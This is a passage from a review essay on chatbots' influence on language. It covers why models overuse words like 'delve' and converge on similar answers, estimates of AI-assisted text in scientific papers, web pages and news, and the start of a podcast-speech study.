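Speakers' vocabulary should change first, then their grammar, then their accent. Adults borrow words easily, so new vocabulary should turn up in their unaided speech within months or years. Any effect on accent should be limited to people who talk with chatbots aloud. If grammar changed as quickly as vocabulary, that would count against the comparison with earlier media.

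Groups that use chatbots heavily should change faster than groups that don't. The Glasgow results suggest that attachment may matter more than hours of use, so people who turn to chatbots for emotional support might pick up more of the chatbots' wording than people who use them just as much to look things up. To test this, researchers would have to record the same people before and after they started using chatbots for support, because a single survey could not rule out that people prefer a chatbot that already talks as they do.

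If chatbots affect speech as television seems to have done in Glasgow, they should mostly speed up existing trends. AI-favoured words that were already becoming more common before November 2022 would gain the most in human speech. Anyone who ignored that earlier rise would overestimate chatbots' effect.

People will probably start to avoid a linguistic feature once they recognize it as typical of chatbots, as some seem to have done with "delve". The Glasgow adolescents could hardly identify the London features, so they had little reason to avoid them. Words that the public mocks as signs of AI writing should therefore become less common, while words that chatbots overuse just as much but nobody has noticed should keep spreading. An experiment could separate the effect of recognition from that of exposure. Two groups would read the same text, labelled as a chatbot's for one group and as a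 person's for the other, and the researchers would count how many of its words each group used afterwards. The label could well matter, because Giles and two colleagues found in 1982 that people adjusted their speech towards how they believed their partner talked, regardless of how the partner actually talked.

Speakers will probably also avoid a chatbot's words more when their group has its own words for the same things and takes pride in them. Teenagers with a lot of their own slang might avoid a chatbot's adjectives in conversation but use them freely in school essays.

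### Where the comparison with dialect contact fails

Someone who accommodates to a neighbour, as settlers in New Zealand did, has to produce the new forms personally. A chatbot user can paste in a paragraph full of words they have never used and may not remember the next day. Written language could therefore change very fast without anyone learning the new forms, and it could change back just as fast if people stopped using chatbots.

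A chatbot's style can also change suddenly, whereas a neighbour's accent is fairly stable over a lifetime and a soap opera keeps its setting for decades. A company can train a new model to use "meticulous" less, and millions of users will then see the word less often. Users can also ask a chatbot for a different style, which they can't do with a newsreader. Dialect research offers little guidance on speakers whose habits a company can change.

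The comparison is weakest for values. People can pick up a vowel without noticing and without any reason to prefer it, but they can examine a moral or political opinion, argue about it and reject it. On Martha's Vineyard, Labov treated people's attitudes to the island as the cause of their vowels. The Glasgow adolescents picked up London consonants without coming to like London speech. Someone who picks up a chatbot's words may not have picked up its opinions, so researchers have to measure those opinions directly to find out whether they have spread.

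## Why different chatbots favour the same words and ideas

Chatbots can move everyone's language in one direction only if their own language shares that tendency. Rival companies build the leading chatbots and keep most training details secret, yet their models overuse many of the same words and often give similar answers to open questions. Much of the evidence on causes comes from biomedical abstracts, where the vocabulary changed suddenly, and from the few developers that release versions of a model from both before and after post-training.

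### Twenty-one overused words

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and found about 7,300 words that became significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. Starting with the words that rose most steeply, they set aside those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50 words whose rise had no obvious cause.

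They then checked which of the 50 words ChatGPT overuses. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one of the words were significantly more common in the new abstracts than in the originals. These words include "delves", which went from 0.21 uses per million words in PubMed to 14.38, and "underscores", from 4.5 to 45.19.

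OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training text, so Juzek and Ward looked at material of the kind it probably contains, including Wikipedia, news and preprint abstracts. All of it used the 21 words far less often than ChatGPT did, which suggests that the training text alone does not explain why ChatGPT uses them so much. Another suggested explanation was that "delve" is common in Nigerian English and that raters from Nigeria had passed it on. A collection of texts from different national varieties of English did not support this, but it has only about a million words for most varieties, too few to say much about a word as rare as "delve".

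Juzek and Ward tested whether the model's design was responsible by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that have the same architecture. Llama 2 Base has only had pre-training, while Llama 2 Chat has also had fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. The researchers measured how well each version predicted the original abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones, with a lower score meaning better prediction.

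| Abstracts | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

For the base version of Meta's model, human abstracts and ChatGPT's abstracts were about equally predictable. For the chat version, ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable, even though OpenAI made ChatGPT. This suggests that the difference came from post-training, and that post-training at Meta and at OpenAI pushed in a similar direction. It does not show that the 21 words caused the difference, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in other ways too.

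Juzek and Ward therefore suspected human feedback, but their first direct test was inconclusive. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The participants showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

### A small preference among raters

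In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and Instruct versions of the newer Llama 3.2 to continue. The Instruct version has had post-training. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base version's text and 124.9 times in the Instruct version's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4, though the lower figure rests on only one or two uses. Of 32 words that earlier studies had identified as typical of AI, 28 were more common in the Instruct version's text. Feedback is not the only difference between the versions, but Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that the other differences cause word overuse.

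The researchers then imitated the feedback stage. The Instruct version wrote hundreds of abstracts on each of 50 topics, and the researchers picked 30 pairs. The two abstracts in each pair were similar in length but differed greatly in how many Instruct-favoured words they contained. The researchers left out any abstract with one of the 21 notorious words, so that raters would not react to "delve" again. Because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, the researchers recruited 400 people in such countries, 90% of them in Africa.

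The raters chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis, which allows for differences between raters and between abstracts, gives the same percentage with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference from 50% could easily be due to chance. The preference was stronger, at 54.5%, in pairs without the word "nuanced", and reversed in pairs with it, but the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards.

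If the preference is real, its origin is still unclear. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have learned younger people's usage. Or raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

### How training magnifies a preference

A preference of a few percentage points can matter because of how developers use it. In the standard method, they train a reward model to predict which answers raters will prefer, and then adjust the LLM to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. If this training worked perfectly, the tuned model would satisfy

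π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible answer. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model (the LLM before this stage) gives that answer, and π\*(y|x) is the probability after tuning. The reward r(x,y) is the answer's score. β is a positive number that the developer chooses, and a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to make the probabilities of all answers add up to one.

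For a choice between two answers, the scaling cancels out. If one has a reward advantage of Δr over the other, then

new odds = old odds × exp(Δr/β).

Suppose the reference model uses "delve" in a certain place 10% of the time, and the word has a reward advantage of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the odds of "delve" rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, from 0.11 (0.1/0.9) to 0.82. The model would then use the word there about 45% of the time.

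A reward advantage of 0.2 is small. Reward models commonly assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−Δr)),

which is about 55% when Δr is 0.2. Raters who were almost evenly split could thus turn an occasional word into one that the model uses nearly half the time. How far it goes depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Chance of "delve" after tuning |
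|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 86% |

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the experiment. At β = 0.1, raters would have to prefer answers with "underscore" about 58% of the time to produce the 29-fold rise in Llama's use of the word. The 52.4% preference that Juzek and Ward measured would multiply the odds by only about 2.6, and that preference was for whole abstracts with several favoured words. So either the real raters had stronger preferences, or Meta's training let the model change more, or something else in post-training contributed. The formula also simplifies the process, since real training stops short of the optimum and rewards whole answers, not single words.

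### Raters' taste for the familiar

Human feedback can also narrow a model's range without favouring any particular word. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and that four cities make up 75% of Gemma-3's answers when it is asked for a city. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, the mode being the most common answer.

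Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to raters' liking for familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same score for correctness, yet raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The researchers measured typicality by how probable a base model considered the text. They write the reward as

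r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the tuning formula gives

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When α is above zero, γ is above one, so raising probabilities to the power γ widens the gaps between them. If the reference model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a γ of 2 raises the most common joke's share to 66%. A γ of 5 raises it to 92% and cuts the third joke's share to about 1%.

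The reward model used in training can narrow the range of answers further. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, and the raters often disagreed. Reward models' scores matched the average human ratings less closely when people considered the answers about equally good. A chatbot trained on such scores may learn to favour one answer when people would accept several.

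This could help explain why rival companies' models converge. If base models learn similar favourites from the skewed training text that Sourati and colleagues describe, sharpening each model towards its own favourite also makes the models more alike.

But a taste for the familiar cannot explain "delve", which was rare in human writing, or Elias, a lighthouse keeper who keeps turning up in stories by leading models. Elias is an uncommon name in literature and on the web. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the source of such stories in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. Of the 78,958 stories in the model's post-training data, about 3,053 (under 4%) contained the name or one of ten other unusual words typical of these stories. Yet these stories had a disproportionate influence on what the model wrote. Apparently, a few thousand documents late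 in training can influence a model's writing more than billions from an earlier stage. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training may favour these stories because they are the least likely to offend, but they have not tested this.

Other habits have no tested explanation yet. *Artificial Epanorthosis (2026)* attributes models' frequent use of "not X, but Y" to advertising copy on the web and to human raters who reward emphasis. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because it did not compare models before and after training on human feedback.

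### How alike the models are

*Artificial Hivemind* contains the largest comparison of models' ideas, as opposed to their words. It sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people type into chatbots. It tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. To compare answers, it converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how closely the lists matched. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical texts score 1.

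Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o both described a line of phone cases with phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". Two models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers could not establish why the answers were so similar. They suggest that companies may share data sources or train on text that other companies' models wrote.

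*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores make models look more alike than they are. The original study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and those hardly resemble each other at all. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the raw scores suggest.

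Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the original study's best-known example with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The original study described metaphors about time as forming two groups, one around a river and one around a weaver. Of the newer models' 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver, and many other comparisons appeared less often. Some of this variety came from answers that listed several metaphors, and among answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1%. The two groups therefore described the newer answers poorly, but mainly because one metaphor was so dominant. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

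Nobody knows whether people would do better on this task, since "time is a river" is an ancient metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but gave up because they suspected an LLM had written most of the answers.

### Comparing models with people

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the values in chatbots' answers with those people prefer. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each person 20 of them, asking which of four possible answers they preferred. Some answers leaned towards tradition and religion and others towards secular reasoning. Another set contrasted security with self-expression. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely,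 and used GPT-4o to judge which way each answer leaned.

People's values varied widely in every country. In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and their range included only 41% of people's scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards the opposite values. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably widen their range of values.

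The comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. The people chose from answers that the researchers had designed to differ, while the models wrote their own. Each person's score is also an average over far fewer requests than a model's, so chance spreads people's scores more. But chance would not make all 21 models lean the same way.

### Asking for more than one answer

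The narrow range partly depends on how people ask. Models can often produce unusual answers but seldom give them first. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for several answers, each with its probability. When someone asks for one joke about coffee, the most typical reply is the most typical joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a spread closer to the variety in the pre-training text.

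In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level with an ordinary request, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. More capable models gained more. But asking for probabilities may not be essential. In tests for *No Single Best Model for Diversity (2026)*, verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, and sometimes worse. On one set of simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalized sampling.

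Zhang, Milli and colleagues had similar success when they asked one model for "four responses that represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that emphasized security rose from 30% to 53%.

A test from November 2026 shows what such prompts can and cannot do across many users. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. Their measure was the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

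Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1),

where cᵢ is the number of characters with name i and N is the total number of characters. With ordinary prompts it averaged 7.3%. Banning the most overused names did not solve the problem, because the models started to repeat other names, more of them invented. Having the model write the story with blanks and then propose several sets of names with probabilities cut repetition by 89%. Adding a program that kept count of earlier names and penalized the common ones brought the cut to 95%, and the chance of a match to 0.4%.

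The counter matters because an ordinary chatbot keeps no record of the names in other people's stories. Two users who each ask for five names could therefore get the same varied list. In the study, overused names also differed between models and languages, so having several chatbots on the market may preserve more variety in names than in metaphors.

### Giving the model a persona

Another common remedy is to tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Of the prompt rewordings that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, telling the model it was a poet known for startling images had the largest effect. It more than tripled one measure of how varied the metaphors were across all 15 models. But the estimated number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so much of the gain may have been in wording.

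Personas do even less to reproduce the disagreements within a group. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe (2026)* reports a test that used 20 opinion-survey questions, with five personas for each, and repeated every combination 50 times. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the answer was the same every time, although real people who fit the same description would disagree.

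*Beyond Marginal Distributions (2026)* compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, a system trained on text from particular groups. Across ten groups, such as liberals, Germans and women, the model given persona prompts answered an average of about ten questions the same way every time. Without a persona, it also did so for ten questions. OpinionGPT averaged 2.5. Training on text written by a group's members thus seems to preserve more of the group's variety than describing the group in a prompt.

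### Changing the training

Most users will never type special prompts, but companies could add such instructions behind the scenes, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, or change the training. According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, one existing retraining method suppresses overused phrases with about 90% effectiveness and less than 1% loss of quality. However, it needs access to the model's weights, and developers have to repeat it for each new version.

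Hiring more varied raters is not enough on its own, because raters can only choose among the answers they see. If a religious person and an atheist both ask for help with grief, and all the answers on offer are secular, no one could tell from their ratings that one of them would have wanted a prayer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with the most varied public set of ratings then available, whose answers came from 21 models. Four standard methods of adjusting a model failed to teach it the full range of values from that set, but all four did much better when the answers came from a single model told to make them differ. The researchers then used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries they had surveyed.

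Developers also have a commercial reason to want variety, because a model that keeps trying the same solution learns little from further training. In October 2026, *PRISM (2026)* still treated mode collapse as an unsolved problem and proposed a way to preserve variety in mathematics and coding. Chatbots that adapt to each user could be another remedy. In the mathematical model of Thejaswi and colleagues, such chatbots can keep writers' styles distinct indefinitely if each one learns enough from its own user rather than mainly from the population as a whole.

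## AI-favoured words in written language

Researchers have found that the words chatbots overuse have also become more common in scientific papers, web pages and news articles since ChatGPT's release. Their counts cover more text than any other evidence on chatbots and language, but it is hard to tell from them how much people's own habits have changed.

### How to measure excess vocabulary

Words come in and out of fashion without any help from chatbots, so a rise after 2022 proves little unless it exceeds what the earlier trend would have produced. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a solution from studies of the Covid pandemic, which estimated how many people would have died in normal times and subtracted that from the actual number of deaths. For each word, they take the share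 of abstracts that contain it at least once and extend its recent growth in a straight line:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021).

The excess is a word's observed share minus its expected share. If the word was becoming rarer, the expected share is its 2022 share, which keeps the estimate of the excess cautious. The calculation leaves out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected that year's data.

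Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. They found the word "enhance", for example, in 28.1% of those from 2021 and 29.2% of those from 2022. If the share had kept rising by 1.1 percentage points a year, it would have been 31.4% in 2024. The observed share was 52.1%, which is 20.7 points higher.

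Of every 1,000 articles, 521 contained "enhance", when the earlier trend would have led to 314. If LLMs are the only reason for the difference, they must have processed at least 207 of the 1,000. Researchers treat this figure as a lower bound because an LLM does not put "enhance" into every text, and some of the articles it worked on would have contained the word anyway.

### Biomedical papers

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. The gap for "potential" was 5.2 points in 2024, so on this reasoning an LLM had processed at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts. To raise this lower bound, the team counted abstracts that contained any of 291 rarer words, which gave a gap of 13.6 points. A separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. Their main estimate, the average of the two, is that LLMs processed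 at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year.

The kind of word that became more common also suggests that LLMs were responsible. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words appeared far more often than expected, and nearly all of them were related to subject matter, such as "respiratory". In 2024, 454 words did, nearly all of them related to style, and two-thirds of the style words were verbs. A new research topic would not make scientists in many fields write "underscores" 14 times as often as expected.

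Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied the same approach to engineering abstracts and got 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) also checked control words, which should not have been affected. They appeared in 89,617 abstracts in 2024, less than 3% more than the projected 87,318.

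The simple gap can fall far short of the true share. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why. Let h be the share of human-written texts that contain a word, m the share of LLM-processed texts that contain it, and β the share of texts that an LLM has processed. The observed share f is then

f = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (f − h)/(m − h).

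The share of abstracts written with AI help must be at least (f − h)/(1 − h), where f is the observed share of abstracts containing a given word and h is the share expected without AI. This is a minimum because the share of AI-assisted abstracts containing the word is unknown, and the formula uses its highest possible value, 100%. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in the sample contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. AI therefore helped write at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of them, which is a tighter lower bound than the 17-point gap itself.

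Holzwarth and colleagues then used sets of words so large that almost every LLM-processed text should contain at least one. This puts m close to 1, so they treat the result as an estimate of β itself. They estimate that LLMs were used in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in December 2025. The figure for full papers includes those in which an LLM polished only a few paragraphs. In passages of equal length, they found signs of LLMs twice as often in discussion sections as in methods sections. The estimates are high but believable, since over 70% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used LLMs to help with writing.

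Use of these words grew most where authors had used them least. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of 251 marker words, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025 the shares were 96% and 95%. Holzwarth and colleagues call this strong convergence. But two groups near 100% can hardly differ on this measure, even if one uses the words much more often.

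Estimates of LLM use vary widely between countries, from 28% in the UK to 85% in South Korea in 2025. Differences in editing may explain part of this variation. Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the words LLMs favour.

### When the projection itself is wrong

The 89% figure depends on a straight line that extends three years past its last data point. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) tested such lines on years before ChatGPT, when the true excess should be zero, using part of a collection of 398,296 Korean abstracts. The false excess was 0.1 to 2.2 points for single words and at most 2.9 points for sets of words. If English behaves similarly, a gap of two points could be error, but a gap of 13.5 points is well beyond it.

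Korean abstracts showed no excess of AI-favoured words in 2023. An excess appeared in late 2024, about a year later than in the English abstracts of the same articles. Lee's lower bound for the first eight months of 2026 was 33%. The verb *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%. Plainer verbs such as *araboda* ("look into") fell to about a quarter of their expected frequency.

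Some of the excess may come from changes in what researchers study. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all classified as style words, the bound for 2026 fell from 33% to 14.7%. But a shorter word list also matches fewer abstracts, so changes in topic may not explain the whole drop.

### The best-known words have faded

Judging by "delve" alone, scientists now seem to be giving up chatbots. The table shows Thelwall and Kousha's figures for the share of MDPI articles that contained each word.

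| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| underscoring | 0.4% | 8.3% | 17.2% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

Of 80 tracked terms, 30 became less common in 2025. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found when several of these words began to decline in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. "Delve" and "intricate" started falling in the spring of 2024, just after researchers had publicly identified such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which drew less attention, kept rising. Geng and Trotta think authors removed the words that had drawn attention, because a change in the models would have taken longer to show up in published abstracts.

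This fits the expectation that people avoid a feature once they recognize it as a chatbot's, at least when they edit a text. It is only weak evidence about whether they also avoid it when they talk. The list of AI-favoured words has also changed because newer models favour different ones. Lee had models write Korean abstracts and found that a Korean model released in late 2024 used the words that peaked that year, some of which have since been replaced by others. Anyone who tracks a fixed list of words will therefore miss more and more AI text.

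### Web pages

Outside science, Bestvater and colleagues at Pew ran an AI-text detector on 10,000 English-language web pages from each of 49 snapshots taken since January 2021, about 490,000 pages in all. Their July 2026 figures, 10% of all pages and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release, come from this series. For pages dated after the release, they also counted typical features of AI writing per 10,000 words. Their vocabulary list has 27 entries, including "delve", "tapestry" and "crucial".

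| Period | AI vocabulary | Em dashes |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 |
| Second half of 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 |
| First half of 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 |
| Second half of 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 |
| First half of 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 |
| First half of 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 |

AI-favoured words became roughly twice as common in a year, and their use has been nearly flat since. Em dashes were no more common in 2024 than in early 2023, but their use had doubled by 2026. The early 2023 figures are the least certain, because only dated pages a few months old could qualify then, and there cannot have been many.

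AI writing kept spreading after the vocabulary levelled off. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. The vocabulary probably levelled off because the word list suits the models of 2023 better than later ones, and because writers have learned to cut its most notorious entries. The list also includes everyday words such as "key" and "significant", which could hide a fall in rare ones like "delve".

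### Detector errors and changing samples

A detector misses some AI text and flags some human text. If π is the true share of pages with AI text, s the share of those pages that the detector catches, and e the share of human pages that it flags by mistake, then

flagged share = sπ + e(1 − π).

Pew reports the flagged share without correcting it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated s and e from texts of known origin and from pages older than ChatGPT. They then ran Pew's detector, and a second one for English, on 5.1 million pages and corrected the results. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained text that AI had written or edited.

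The English figure is more than three times Pew's for the month before. Pew's detector has a false-positive rate of about 1%, so both figures could be right only if it caught just 28% of AI pages. That would be a low detection rate, so differences in the samples may also explain part of the gap. For example, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, and such pages make up much of the archive. The true level is therefore quite uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise. In the corrected figures, the rise accelerated from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since.

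AI text is also less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the top-ranked sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the bottom-ranked sites, such as small-business and personal sites. The pages people read may therefore contain less AI text, on average, than web pages overall.

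Detectors have particular trouble with new models and with mixed authorship. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), a detector trained on text that GPT-4 had rewritten caught only 0.2% of GPT-5.4's rewrites. Detectors trained on earlier models still worked for most new ones, and the worst failures came where the models' vocabulary had changed most. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT when the researchers counted only verdicts that AI wrote the whole text. With one detector, false alarms became about ten times as common when they also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. This matters for the web studies, since both count pages that AI only edited.

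The choice of texts, and changes in them over time, can also skew estimates. Web pages have become longer since 2019, and detectors work better on long texts, so detectors would find more AI text even if its share stayed the same. Visokay and colleagues correct for this. Pew's 35% comes from the 10–15% of pages that carry a date, which Bestvater and colleagues say are not a random selection. In Lee's Korean data, shifts in the mix of journals and the layout of abstracts at first made some words look 30 times too common in a year before ChatGPT.

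### News in 34 languages

Most research on AI-favoured words covers only English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, extended it to news writing in languages from Afrikaans to Ukrainian. No one had lists of chatbots' favourite words for most of these, so Juzek began by making them. He cut news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, complete up to 100,000 of them in each language. He then ranked words by

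log(share of the model's endings with the word / share of the journalists' endings with it),

counting only the first 12 words of each ending. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'.

Words with similar meanings were overused in unrelated languages. Verbs for emphasizing or highlighting were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including German *betonen* and Spanish *subrayar*. Nouns for importance or priority made the list in 20 languages, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18. Juzek suggests that models may learn preferences mainly from English and carry them over to words with similar meanings in other languages. The lists reflect OpenAI's models. In English, the ranking from Anthropic's Claude Haiku was similar, but Google's Gemini's was much less so.

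Juzek then checked whether the 20 most overused words in each language had become more common in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of words the model and journalists used equally fell by 4.5%. The AI-favoured words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight.

AI-favoured words rose by 25.5% in English news, a much smaller increase than in scientific writing. The median term on Thelwall and Kousha's list became 3.5 times as common in MDPI articles between 2021 and 2025. The comparison is rough, because their list consists largely of words already known to have risen in scientific writing and their figures run a year later. But a smaller rise in news makes sense, since journalists mostly write in a language they have mastered and would need less help than scientists writing in a second language.

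The results for single languages are less reliable than the average. The archive consists of shuffled sentences with no record of their sources, so Juzek could not check whether its mix of news outlets had changed. AI-favoured words fell by 22.2% in Korean and 33.2% in Persian, and a change of sources is a more likely cause than journalists avoiding these words. Lee found that the rise in Korean abstracts began only in late 2024, which could explain why AI-favoured words had not increased in Korean news by then, but not why they fell.

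Juzek also notes that the shared pattern does not mean languages are already becoming more alike overall. The pattern does not show that writers within any one language are becoming more alike, either.

### Who chose the word

A scientist might paste in a paragraph from a chatbot, use a chatbot to correct a draft, or write "underscore" unaided after seeing it in other people's papers. The published sentence could be the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether a person chose a word or a chatbot supplied it.

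The third case also weakens the lower bound, because the projection assumes that people's own vocabulary would have continued on its old course. Suppose that, by 2024, reading AI-influenced papers had led authors to use "enhance" in 40% of the articles they wrote without an LLM, instead of the projected 31.4%. The gap attributable to LLM processing would then be 12.1 points rather than 20.7, and the original "lower bound" could be too high. Lee therefore calls the bound conditional. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two causes, but expect people's adoption of the words to be much smaller and slower than direct use of LLMs. Holzwarth and colleagues take the same view, though neither team has measured this adoption.

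Lee found that 7.3% of the 2026 abstracts containing one of the rising words also contained *salpyeoboda*, a plainer verb for "examine", compared with 12.7% of other abstracts. If authors were picking up new words one at a time, the old and new words should appear together more often. The pattern looks more like a model rewriting whole abstracts, although an author who had adopted the entire style could also produce it. Unscripted speech is better evidence of what people have learned, because the speaker isn't using a chatbot's draft.

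## AI-favoured words in unscripted speech

Two research teams have looked for AI-favoured words in podcast conversations, where speakers mostly choose their words on the spot. One team also ran an experiment to test whether people keep using a chatbot's words after the chat ends. Hiromu Yakura, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, told Worldcrunch that he began the larger project after noticing that he had started to say "delve".

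### Finding real conversation

Yakura and colleagues analysed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and found that use of "delve" rose clearly after ChatGPT's release. But academics often speak from notes that a chatbot may have helped to write. So for the July 2026 version of their study, the researchers also sampled 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between 2017 and April 2026 and used two filters to find spontaneous talk.

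The first filter took ten minutes from the middle of each episode and required at least two speakers and four exchanges between them. This removed monologues but could still let through scripted conversations. For the second filter, three people listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, going by "ums", repetitions, corrections and other slips. The researchers trained a program on these ratings, and it was about 90% accurate on episodes outside its training data. The two filters left 824,634 episodes, totalling 737,083 hours.

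The researchers transcribed every episode with the same speech-recognition program. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software, and such a change could inflate the counts of other words too. The researchers also used a language model to exclude irrelevant meanings, such as references to Taylor Swift or the programming language Swift when counting "swift".

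### Scoring the words

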